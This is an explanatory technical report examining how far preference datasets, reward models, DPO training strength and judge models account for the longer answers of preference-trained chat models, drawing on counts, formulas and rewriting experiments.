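# How Far Preference Data Explains the Length of Aligned Models' Answers

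## Preference training and the question of length

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. Developers first train the model to predict text and then to imitate example answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. They then adjust the SFT model using comparisons, each of which records that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Models tend to write longer answers after preference training.

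When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it admitted that the model was "often excessively verbose" and offered two explanations. One was that the people comparing answers "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The other was over-optimization, which means pushing a model too hard towards an imperfect measure of quality. Researchers have had trouble ever since separating problems in the data from problems in how training uses it.

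Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints the answers of two versions of one model, Tülu 3, to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The preference-trained version wrote a couple of introductory paragraphs, five numbered points, a list of applications, a numbered list of challenges and a closing paragraph, even though its developers had used a variant of the training that controls for length. Lambert judges the information in the two answers to be similar. Some readers would find the second answer easier to use, and others would call it padded.

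### Preference pairs and the reward model

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). For the prompt "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", one response might be "Jupiter", while the other names Jupiter and adds its diameter, its mass and the Great Red Spot. A rater picks one, and the dataset records the choice but not the reason for it.

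Preference pairs are made in different ways. For ChatGPT, OpenAI sampled several completions of a message and had its trainers rank them. Lambert describes how UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the best of several scored responses to each prompt with a randomly drawn worse one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets. In WebGPT, people judged answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the labels come from upvotes on the technical forum StackExchange. In RLCD, the worse response comes from adding an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt, with no one judging the results. However the pairs are made, "chosen" means only better than the alternative, so both responses may be wrong or far too long.

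To learn from such choices, a program has to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

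A reward model is a language model refitted to output one such score instead of the next word. Developers train it by minimising, over all the pairs, the loss

−log sigmoid( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The loss is indifferent to how the model gets there. Any feature that helps to predict the choices will do, and all of them end up in the same number; *Lecture 8*, from the slides that accompany Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the ingredients. Length is an easy feature to pick up, since a model needs no understanding of planets to register that one answer is longer than another.

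### RLHF and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model under training, known as the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the policy could drift into odd text on which the scores mean little. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

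maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL( policy ‖ SFT model )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets the price of moving.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. A small β can therefore greatly amplify a reward for length. For illustration, suppose a reward model adds 0.002 for every token (a word or piece of a word), regardless of content. Of two equally good responses, one with 100 extra tokens scores 0.2 higher. Under Bradley–Terry, this is a 55% preference for the longer response, which someone reading the pairs could easily miss. With β at 0.5, the best policy multiplies the SFT model's odds of the longer response against the shorter by about 1.5. With β at 0.05,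 the factor is about 55. Training may not reach the exact solution, but a slight preference for length in the labels does not guarantee a small effect on the answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They turned the exact solution around so that it expresses the reward through the policy. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response and π₀(y) for the probability under the SFT model. The reward then equals β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

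−log sigmoid( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

The quantity β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] is DPO's implicit reward. It is high when the policy has become much more likely than the SFT model to write the response y. Each training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, and the step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Reward models are trained on the same comparison between chosen and rejected responses, so a bias in the pairs, such as one toward longer answers, can affect DPO too.

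### Judge models and win rates

After training a policy, developers want to know whether it has improved. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the test is again a comparison. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Votes are slow and expensive to gather, so many developers instead use a judge model, a language model that receives the prompt and both responses and chooses between them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another.

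Comparisons between models are usually summarized by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's response beats another's. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, uses a fixed list of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better than a baseline model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means the tested model is level with the baseline.

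Judges that agree closely with people may still favour length, because people may favour it too. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlpacaEval's designers at first did not control for length because, in the data they analysed, human raters had shown similar biases.

### Length, verbosity and length bias

Length is a count of tokens, words or characters. Verbosity is harder to define. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a response verbose if it could be compressed into fewer tokens without losing meaning. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, count the characters beyond the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. The definitions give different results when a user asks only for the name of the largest planet and the answer also includes Jupiter's diameter. Removing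 the diameter would lose meaning, so only the second definition counts it as excess. That definition is closer to what people complain about, because a true but unwanted fact still takes time to read. Verbosity therefore means words that add nothing the reader needs, and it depends on the request. The diameter would be welcome in reply to "Tell me about the largest planet."

Length bias is a person's or model's preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give a more exact test in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If the expected true quality of a response doesn't change with its length when the prompt and all other measured features are held fixed, then length is a spurious feature and rewarding it is a bias.

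Length seldom varies alone. Longer answers often contain more, and Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize for that reason. Lambert reads the votes on Chatbot Arena as showing that average users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones. He gives the example of Starling Beta, a 2024 model that climbed ten places there after preference training made its answers longer, in a way he thinks helped the raters. Judge models can also respond to completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them, in some cases pairing a complete response with a truncated copy, and the judges correctly picked the complete, longer one 88 to 100% of the time. A dataset whose chosen responses run long could therefore reflect the raters' bias, their good sense, or some of each.

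### The chain of claims and its rivals

The claim that preference data explains the length of answers depends on four steps. First, the labels in preference pairs favour longer responses. Second, the reward model, or DPO's implicit reward, learns this preference. Third, training the policy to maximise that reward makes its answers longer. Fourth, evaluators with the same preference rate the longer answers as better, which is how Singhal and colleagues could find that much of the measured gain from training was a gain in length. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold, and each has other explanations that do not involve raters preferring long text.

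Besides rater bias toward length, there are two possible explanations for why the chosen responses in preference data are longer. The first is how the pairs were built. If a model told to be unhelpful writes briefly, the chosen response in every RLCD-style pair will be longer, even though no rater compared the two. Fixing this would require building the pairs differently, and better instructions to raters would not help. The second is that raters may choose fuller answers because they find them more useful. In that case, the preference for length is accurate information, and a policy that follows it is working as intended, at least on prompts like the ones the raters saw.

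A reward model can generalise from the same labels in more than one way. If the chosen responses in a dataset are both longer and more accurate than the rejected ones, a score for accuracy and a score for length may fit the pairs about equally well. The two scores will disagree only on new responses where the longer one is not the more accurate. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares five reward models in use on school mathematics problems, counting how often each scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. A model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was the verbose one and about half the time when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise; for one from AllenAI,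 the figures were 81% for concise and 56% for verbose. The models differ in architecture as well as in training data, so the comparison cannot show what caused these differences, but it does show that not every reward model favours length.

The training objective is a rival explanation for length, since it determines how much a given lean toward longer answers changes the model's output. In the invented example above, the same reward led to two very different outcomes, depending on β. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report that models lengthen their answers by far more than the gap between chosen and rejected responses, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that simply copies its data. OpenAI, in a post on sycophancy, describes weighing several reward signals together, including correctness, safety and whether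 users like the answers, so preference pairs may be only one of the influences on length in commercial models.

The evaluator is the last link in the chain. A judge that favours long answers cannot lengthen them by itself, but it affects which models developers keep and publish. A judge's preference for length can also enter at the start of the chain. Lambert notes that many new projects use AI feedback in place of human comparisons, so a language model may both label the pairs and grade the result. It is somewhat unclear how strongly current judges favour length. Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* leaned towards longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, and found verbosity bias below 0.011 for every one. The paper warns against generalising from a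 single rubric and a single way of measuring length differences. Still, the judges of 2026 seem to favour length less than the early worries about GPT-4 would suggest.

Attributing a behaviour to data means predicting how the behaviour would change if the data were different. This requires specifying an alternative dataset, then working out or observing how long the answers become with the same model and training method. Counting how often the longer response wins is not enough, because it describes only the existing data. One alternative is a length-balanced dataset. Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in length between the two responses and discarded some until, for example, chosen responses that were 20 tokens longer than the rejected ones were no more common than those that were 20 tokens shorter. Flipping labels or rewriting responses might give different results. An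 influence function estimates the effect of a smaller change, giving a single pair slightly more or less weight. In the invented example, the lengthening disappears if the reward for each extra token is zero and nearly disappears if β is large enough, so the data's lean towards longer responses and the training objective both cause it. The share of the lengthening due to the data is therefore defined only once the training method is specified.

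## Length in preference datasets: what the counts show

A simple way to check whether a dataset's labels favour longer responses is to measure how often the longer response in a pair is the chosen one. This share is the dataset's longer-is-better accuracy, and it would be near 50% if length were unrelated to the labels.

Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. All three datasets lean towards length, but none heavily. Sampling noise can't explain even WebGPT's result, because the standard error for its 19,600 pairs is under half a percentage point.

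Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, ran a larger and more recent count on votes from Chatbot Arena. Across 155,577 single-turn comparisons, excluding tied votes, users chose the shorter response 40.3% of the time. The total includes pairs of equal length, so users chose the longer response at most 59.7% of the time. Counting words instead of characters barely changes the result.

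To see what such a figure is worth to a reward model, imagine one that can tell only which of two responses is longer, and that adds a fixed bonus b to that one's score. Under Bradley–Terry, it predicts that the longer response wins with probability sigmoid(b). The loss is lowest when this probability matches the observed share, so on WebGPT

b = log(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23

The table gives the same sum for the other datasets, along with the accuracy of a model that read the text. For the first three datasets, that model is a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on the pairs. For Chatbot Arena, it is Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that Driss and colleagues prompted to pick the better response.

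| Dataset | Longer-is-better accuracy | Bonus b | Accuracy of a model that read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.23 | 61.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.39 | 70% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.54 | 80% |
| Chatbot Arena | at most 59.7% | at most 0.39 | 68.1% |

On WebGPT, a rule that only counts tokens would trail the trained reward model by about six points. The reward model beats chance by 11.5 points and the token counter by 5.7, about half as much. The ratio is a little under half on Stack and RLCD, and could be slightly over half on Chatbot Arena. This doesn't mean that length accounts for half of what these models have learned about preferences, because a model that ignored length entirely would still agree with the token counter whenever the better answer happened to be longer.

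### Mean lengths

Longer-is-better accuracy counts a response that is one token longer the same as one that is three times as long. Average lengths show the size of the difference. Park and colleagues report them for two datasets with human labels: Anthropic HH, a set of dialogues that raters compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Reddit TL;DR, a set of short summaries of Reddit posts. The table adds two newer datasets. The figures for PiKa, a synthetic set, come from *PIKA* (2025), and those for Skywork-Preference come from *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which lists them under W and L, the usual shorthand for winner and loser.

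| Dataset | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | +5% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | +8% |
| PiKa | 5,343 characters | 4,969 characters | +7.5% |
| Skywork-Preference | 2,057 tokens | 2,337 tokens | −12% |

The gaps are small, and one is in the opposite direction. They should also be compared with how much lengths vary in each dataset. HH response lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so the gap of 3.9 tokens is only a twentieth of a standard deviation. TL;DR summaries are all fairly short, so their smaller gap of 2.7 tokens is a fifth of a standard deviation. Relative to the variation in length, the TL;DR gap is about four times as large.

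Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured response lengths in HH again and found the chosen response longer by 2.87 words, or 16 characters, on average. They call this "consistent but modest". Their mean lengths, 956 and 940 characters, look far too high for answers of 80 tokens and probably include the earlier dialogue that both responses share. The shared dialogue doesn't affect the difference, which is roughly four tokens, so the two counts of HH agree. Oprea and Bâra also gave a reward model the response length as an extra input. Its ROC-AUC, a measure of how well its scores separate chosen from rejected responses (0.5 is chance), rose from 0.74 to 0.77. Adding a toxicity score instead raised it to 0.80, so on this dataset length is one of several features that modestly help predict which response was chosen.

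The broadest survey, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), charted the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in 14 datasets from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chosen responses were generally longer, which Hu and colleagues read as a length bias in human labelling. The choice of datasets doesn't support that reading very well. The survey's version of Anthropic HH has GPT-4's answers in place of the original chosen ones, HC3 compares answers by human experts with ChatGPT's, and a third set takes its labels from a reward model. UltraFeedback appears twice, in two cleaned-up versions, and some of the other entries are mixtures of existing datasets, so the survey amounts to fewer than 14 independent observations. It shows that longer chosen responses are common in the data developers download, but not that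 human raters produced the pattern.

### How collecting the data creates a tilt

Written criteria can favour length without mentioning it. Park and colleagues report that the human evaluators of TL;DR summaries judged quality and informativeness. A longer summary has room for more of the original post, so a rater who faithfully judged informativeness would often pick it. Driss and colleagues print the full instructions they gave Gemini 3 Flash for relabelling the Chatbot Arena pairs. The instructions list five criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity where applicable, and "Depth and Detail" ("Does it provide sufficient explanation or insight?"). None of them is brevity. A padded answer might lose on relevance, but the list gives a judge a more direct reason to prefer the fuller response than the shorter one.

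People who upvote replies are given no instructions. *WorldPM* (2025) finds that longer replies on StackExchange tend to have more upvotes. Its explanation is that people who write long replies have usually worked harder on them, which may make the replies better. If so, Stack's 59.6% partly reflects the effort behind longer replies. Favouring length would then be a poor lesson for a language model, which can produce another 300 words without taking any more care.

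When a model scores the responses, the length gap between chosen and rejected responses depends on how the developer turns scores into pairs, as well as on how strongly the scores correlate with length. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 does the scoring, the chosen response is the best of several. Suppose that scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. With two responses per prompt, the higher-scoring one is on average 1.13r standard deviations longer than the other. With four, the top one is on average 1.03r standard deviations longer than the mean and the other three are 0.34r shorter, a gap of 1.37r. Picking the best of four instead of the better of two therefore widens the length gap by about a fifth, even if r stays the same.

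PiKa works in a similar way, except that a reward model does the scoring and there are five candidates per prompt. *PIKA* reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and score. It argues that length isn't the dominant factor, partly because the longest candidate was chosen for only 30.8% of prompts. Chance is 20% with five candidates, compared with 50% for pairs, so the longest candidate was chosen about one and a half times as often as chance would predict.

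*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives more direct evidence of how a judge's labels affect length. The researchers paired responses from a larger and a smaller model, then labelled the pairs in two ways, either always choosing the larger model's response or letting GPT-4o choose. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. Since the responses were the same, the labels probably caused the difference, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o prefers longer answers. The comparison can't rule out that GPT-4o chose fuller answers because they were better.

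Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues counted, RLCD favors longer responses most strongly. Choosing the longer response matches its label 63.1% of the time. Human taste does not explain this, because RLCD takes its labels from the prompts and not from raters. Its responses average only 45 tokens, which leaves a model told to be unhelpful little room to write a long unhelpful answer.

Pairing a large model's answer with a small one's also fixes the label in advance, but it is hard to predict whether the chosen answers will be longer, so a developer has to measure their lengths. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, draws many of its chosen responses from proprietary models and most of its rejected ones from smaller models. Most responses in both groups are between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long, but the rejected group has more short ones. *The Delta Learning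 Hypothesis* found that the larger model's responses in its pairs were generally shorter, perhaps because weak models repeat themselves. The open model Olmo 3 later used pairs of this type. In the preference data for Tülu 3, an earlier open model, chosen and rejected responses are about equally long.

The choice of prompts matters too. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) sorted the prompts of several open preference datasets by type. Requests for information, many of which ask for detailed explanations, made up 49% of UltraFeedback and 51% of HelpSteer. Editing, planning and brainstorming were rare. Detail is more welcome in an explanation than in a quick edit, so a dataset built mostly from explanations could favour longer answers even with perfect raters.

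Filtering a dataset after labelling can reverse a preference for longer responses. Driss and colleagues used TracIn, a method that estimates how much each training example helps on a chosen task, to keep the tenth of the Chatbot Arena pairs that seemed most useful for judging answers in science, mathematics and coding. Raters had chosen the shorter response in 80.6% of that subset, compared with 40.3% of the full set. With TRAK, another such method, the figure was 45.3%. Neither method changed the raters' votes, so an audit of only the published version of a dataset may measure the filter's effect as much as the raters' preferences.

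### Length or quality?

When raters choose longer answers more often, they may like length, or the longer answers may be better. In an extreme case, *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at several intended levels of quality, and the output intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Human raters preferred the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time. An auditor with only the lengths and the labels would report a longer-is-better accuracy of about 67%, the highest figure in this section, but could not tell whether the raters had noticed length at all.

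Some people want more text. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked a model at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who asked for brevity more often also gave length less weight when they rated responses. This match between requests and ratings suggests that a preference for length is not always a lapse of attention. Calling all of it bias would overstate the problem, as *BA-DPO* (2026) argues for MultiPref, a dataset with human annotators. On the scale of that paper's method, the estimated bias was 0.99 when every win of the longer response counted as bias, but it settled between 0.69 and 0.81 when the method estimated it during training.

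*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that the winning responses in its medical comparisons are systematically longer, even where they score no better on the qualities that matter for patient safety. Preference data can therefore favor longer answers even when they are no better on what a hospital would care about most. This doesn't prove that the extra length was worthless, since readers might value other things in a medical answer besides safety.

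Longer answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on Compar:IA, a French site that works like Chatbot Arena. When its researchers included formatting, length and language in one model of the votes, many of the effects overlapped. Bold text and a varied vocabulary correlated most consistently with winning. Part of the apparent preference for length in raw counts could be a preference for answers that are easy to scan.

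Averages can also hide disagreement about length. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) uses pairs that GPT-4 labelled on behalf of imagined users. Chosen and rejected responses are about equally long overall, but the pairs for AI professors strongly favour longer responses.

### From a small tilt to a large change

The counts also poorly predict how much training will lengthen a model's answers. The gaps in HH and TL;DR are only 5% and 8%, but Park and colleagues' DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

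Reward models show the same mismatch. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each group. WebGPT's data has the weakest tilt toward longer responses of the three datasets, but its reward model had the highest correlation, at 0.72. The correlation was 0.67 for RLCD, whose data has the strongest tilt, and 0.55 for Stack.

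Their explanation is that the reward model learns mostly from a few pairs. Over several rounds of training, they recorded the gap between the model's scores for the two responses in each pair. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, which means the model never learned to tell the responses apart. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, both when this matched the recorded choice and when it didn't. Noisy labels may make this worse. Djuhera and colleagues checked four general-purpose datasets against an independent reward model, which agreed with the recorded choice in only 70 to 80% of pairs. That model is surely wrong in some of the disagreements, but if many labels are close to arbitrary, a simple feature that reliably predicts even a few of them will stand out.

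Answer length also depends on the strength of the training. The bonus of 0.23 that fits WebGPT's 55.7% is slightly larger than the reward gap of 0.2 in the earlier invented example. Depending on β, the same count is therefore compatible with slightly longer answers or with a model that almost always gives the long answer.

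## Do raters prefer longer text when the content is the same?

Measuring the lengths of answers in a dataset can't show whether raters prefer long answers for their length or for their content. Rewriting experiments try to separate the two. The researcher takes one response, produces a longer version with the same content, and checks which version a person or a model prefers. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, which should differ only in length.

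In practice a language model does the rewriting, and it changes more than the instruction asks for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that GPT-4o corrects typos in nearly every rewrite, whatever the instruction says. A reward model might then score the longer version higher for its spelling. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. If the original is short, the language model first lengthens it and then shortens the result, and the original drops out of the comparison:

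effect of length = average of [ r(lengthened) − r(lengthened, then shortened) ]

Both remaining texts have been through the rewriter, so neither should have typos. The proof that side changes like fixing typos cancel assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of side change in both directions, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of length. The first assumption is plausible for typos but less so for length, because a model that lengthens a text has to add something, and it may not remove the same thing when it shortens the text.

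### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied double rewriting to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For length, they had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. They told it to lengthen each answer but "change *nothing* else", and then to shorten the result under the same restriction.

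Three people voted on each of the 100 pairs for every feature. The voters on length came from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for paid studies. They could call a tie, and they had to justify each choice in writing. A majority favoured one version in 89 of the 100 length pairs. The researchers gave the same pairs to three judge models and to four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs.

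They used two measures. For pair i, let m be 1 if the model prefers the longer version and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be 1 or 0 in the same way for the majority of the human voters. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model picks the longer version. The human voters' skew is the average of h, and an ideal model's skew would be close to it. Miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the human majority. A model can match the human skew exactly and still be badly miscalibrated if it picks the longer version in the wrong pairs.

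The reward models had a length skew of 60.1%. The human skew was 33.7%, with majorities choosing the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs. This preference for the shorter version is too large to attribute to chance, though majority voting exaggerates it a little. If each voter independently picked the longer version 39% of the time, majorities would pick it 34% of the time. The three judge models also differed from people more on length than on most of the other features.

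The voters agreed much less than that overall lean suggests. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The length pairs averaged 71.9%, below the 75% expected from three people voting at random between the two answers. Tie votes may have lowered the figure, but the majority label on any single length pair is unreliable, so we learn less about length from miscalibration than from skew.

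The content probably also changed. In the paper's sample pair, the shorter version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds information about jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol levels. It is also worse written, with "muscular fortification through resistance training" in place of stronger muscles. In the same study, people chose the jargon-heavy version of an answer only 20.9% of the time, so they may have voted against some long answers because of their wording.

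### Judge models

The strictest way to lengthen an answer without changing its content is to repeat what it already says. Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this by padding list answers with items already in the list. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) recounts that GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

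That made GPT-4 look nearly immune. Saito and colleagues thought the test too narrow and went back to ordinary pairs from Anthropic HH, using the recorded human choices as the standard instead of rewriting anything. Their measure of bias is

P(judge disagrees with people, given that people chose the shorter response) − P(judge disagrees with people, given that people chose the longer response)

The figure was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Both models agreed with people when people chose the longer response, but often disagreed when people chose the shorter one.

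A positive score doesn't prove that the judge is biased, though. Suppose that the longer response really is better in 60% of pairs and that people mislabel 30% of all pairs at random. A perfect judge would then disagree with people in 39% of the pairs where they chose the shorter response and in 22% of those where they chose the longer one, giving it a bias score of 0.17. GPT-4's score was about twice that, so noise of this size could explain a fair amount of it, but not all.

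Another way to hold quality fixed is to use only the pairs that people rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) did so with spoken versions of Chatbot Arena answers, and every audio model it tested as a judge favoured the longer recording.

*Judging the Judges* also tested rewritten answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions and then expanded its answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with elaboration meant to add no new facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer text minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so +1 means it always preferred the longer text and 0 means it preferred each equally often. The table gives the scores under a plain prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning first, and one that combines reasoning with a scoring rubric and shows each pair in both orders.

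| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Reasoning, rubric, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of such a score can be as high as 0.14. The leanings of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly real. Claude's preference for brevity amounts to a net six pairs and disappears under the other two prompts. GPT-4o is neutral at first but definitely favours longer responses when it has to reason before judging. A developer might well add reasoning and a rubric to get better labels, but with some judges this would tilt the labels towards longer responses. The rubric's five criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning but not brevity, which is also missing from the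 instructions that Driss and colleagues used.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. The scoring checks which text is longer, but in those pairs the longer text is the unpadded original. An earlier version of the scoring relied on position instead and missed these cases. The paper still lists among its main claims that all the judges disliked the expansions, but its corrected scores contradict this for three of the five.

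The test also treats a tie as the right answer, but the human votes in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggest a different standard. A human skew of 33.7% would be −0.33 on this scale, well below Claude's score. The texts differ, so the comparison is loose, but a judge that scores zero may still favor padding more than people do. The experiments in *Judging the Judges* ran from April to June 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the judge models.

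### Solutions that are right or wrong

Correctness in school math is a firmer standard than human taste, because a solution can triple in length and still be correct. *One Bias After Another* had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each, both averaging a little under 200 words. The model then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation and context, which raised their average length to 477 words.

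Each accuracy figure shows how often a model scored a correct solution, either concise or verbose, above an incorrect one. No figure compares the concise and verbose solutions directly. If length made no difference, a model's accuracy would be the same for both. The table also gives the accuracy on verbose solutions after the researchers removed a "length direction" from the model, and the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a broad test set for reward models.

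| Reward model | Correct one concise | Correct one verbose | Verbose, length direction removed | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.61 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa's 83.7% is the second-highest accuracy in the first two columns, but it reflects almost no ability to judge mathematics. When the solutions were of similar length, the model's accuracy was about chance. It picked the correct solution when that was also the longer one, and would presumably have picked a longer wrong solution just as often.

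The four newer models lost between 7 and 25 points when the correct solution was verbose. The fourth column gives evidence that this wasn't simply because the rewriter, a fairly small model, introduced mistakes. The researchers averaged the reward model's internal activations over verbose solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference as the length direction. They then subtracted each response's component along that direction before scoring it. For three of the four newer models, this recovered most of the lost accuracy, which couldn't have happened if the solutions had simply become wrong. However, the direction would also include anything else that the rewriting changed consistently, such as a chattier tone. The researchers rewrote each solution only once, so nothing cancels such side effects.

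The paper's explanation for the losses is that the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove a preference for verbose answers and overcorrected, producing the opposite preference. The three Skywork models give this some support, because they share a training pipeline but use different underlying language models, and all three moved in the same direction.

The last column shows why rewriting is useful. Four of the five models penalise length when the correct answer stays the same, yet all five give higher rewards to longer responses on RewardBench 2. An auditor with only the correlations would wrongly conclude that all five favour length. The positive correlations could come from longer responses being better, or from some prompts drawing answers that are both longer and better rewarded. A further test, in which the models scored 64 candidate answers to each prompt,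 gives some support to the second explanation. Within a prompt, the absolute correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 across the five models.

### When longer text says more

Hu and colleagues object to the idea that raters prefer length itself. They treat the quality a rater sees in an answer as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers traits such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as its conditional entropy given the instruction. Longer answers usually carry more information, which in their view is why raters prefer them.

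One set of experiments used GPT-4 to judge its own normal answers against answers it wrote under special instructions. Answers that repeated the same text three times, adding length but no new information, lost more often than they won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. Answers written to be detailed beat the normal ones, and the normal ones beat answers written to be concise.

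Human raters gave similar results to GPT-4 as judge. Twenty-five professionals and researchers compared GPT-4's answers with the benchmark's standard ones. They preferred the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8% of the time. The rates with GPT-4 as judge were 65.8% and 16.0%. Ten reward models ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order, with average scores of 1.2 for concise, 3.2 for normal and 4.1 for detailed.

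These results look like the reverse of the votes on rewritten pairs, where people chose the shorter text two times out of three, but both make sense if people want information and dislike padding. A model told to give only the most crucial points leaves things out, and readers notice. A model told to lengthen a finished answer without changing anything else has little to add. If this explanation is right, longer responses would win in a dataset of ordinary answers, where length and information rise together, even if no rater cared about length.

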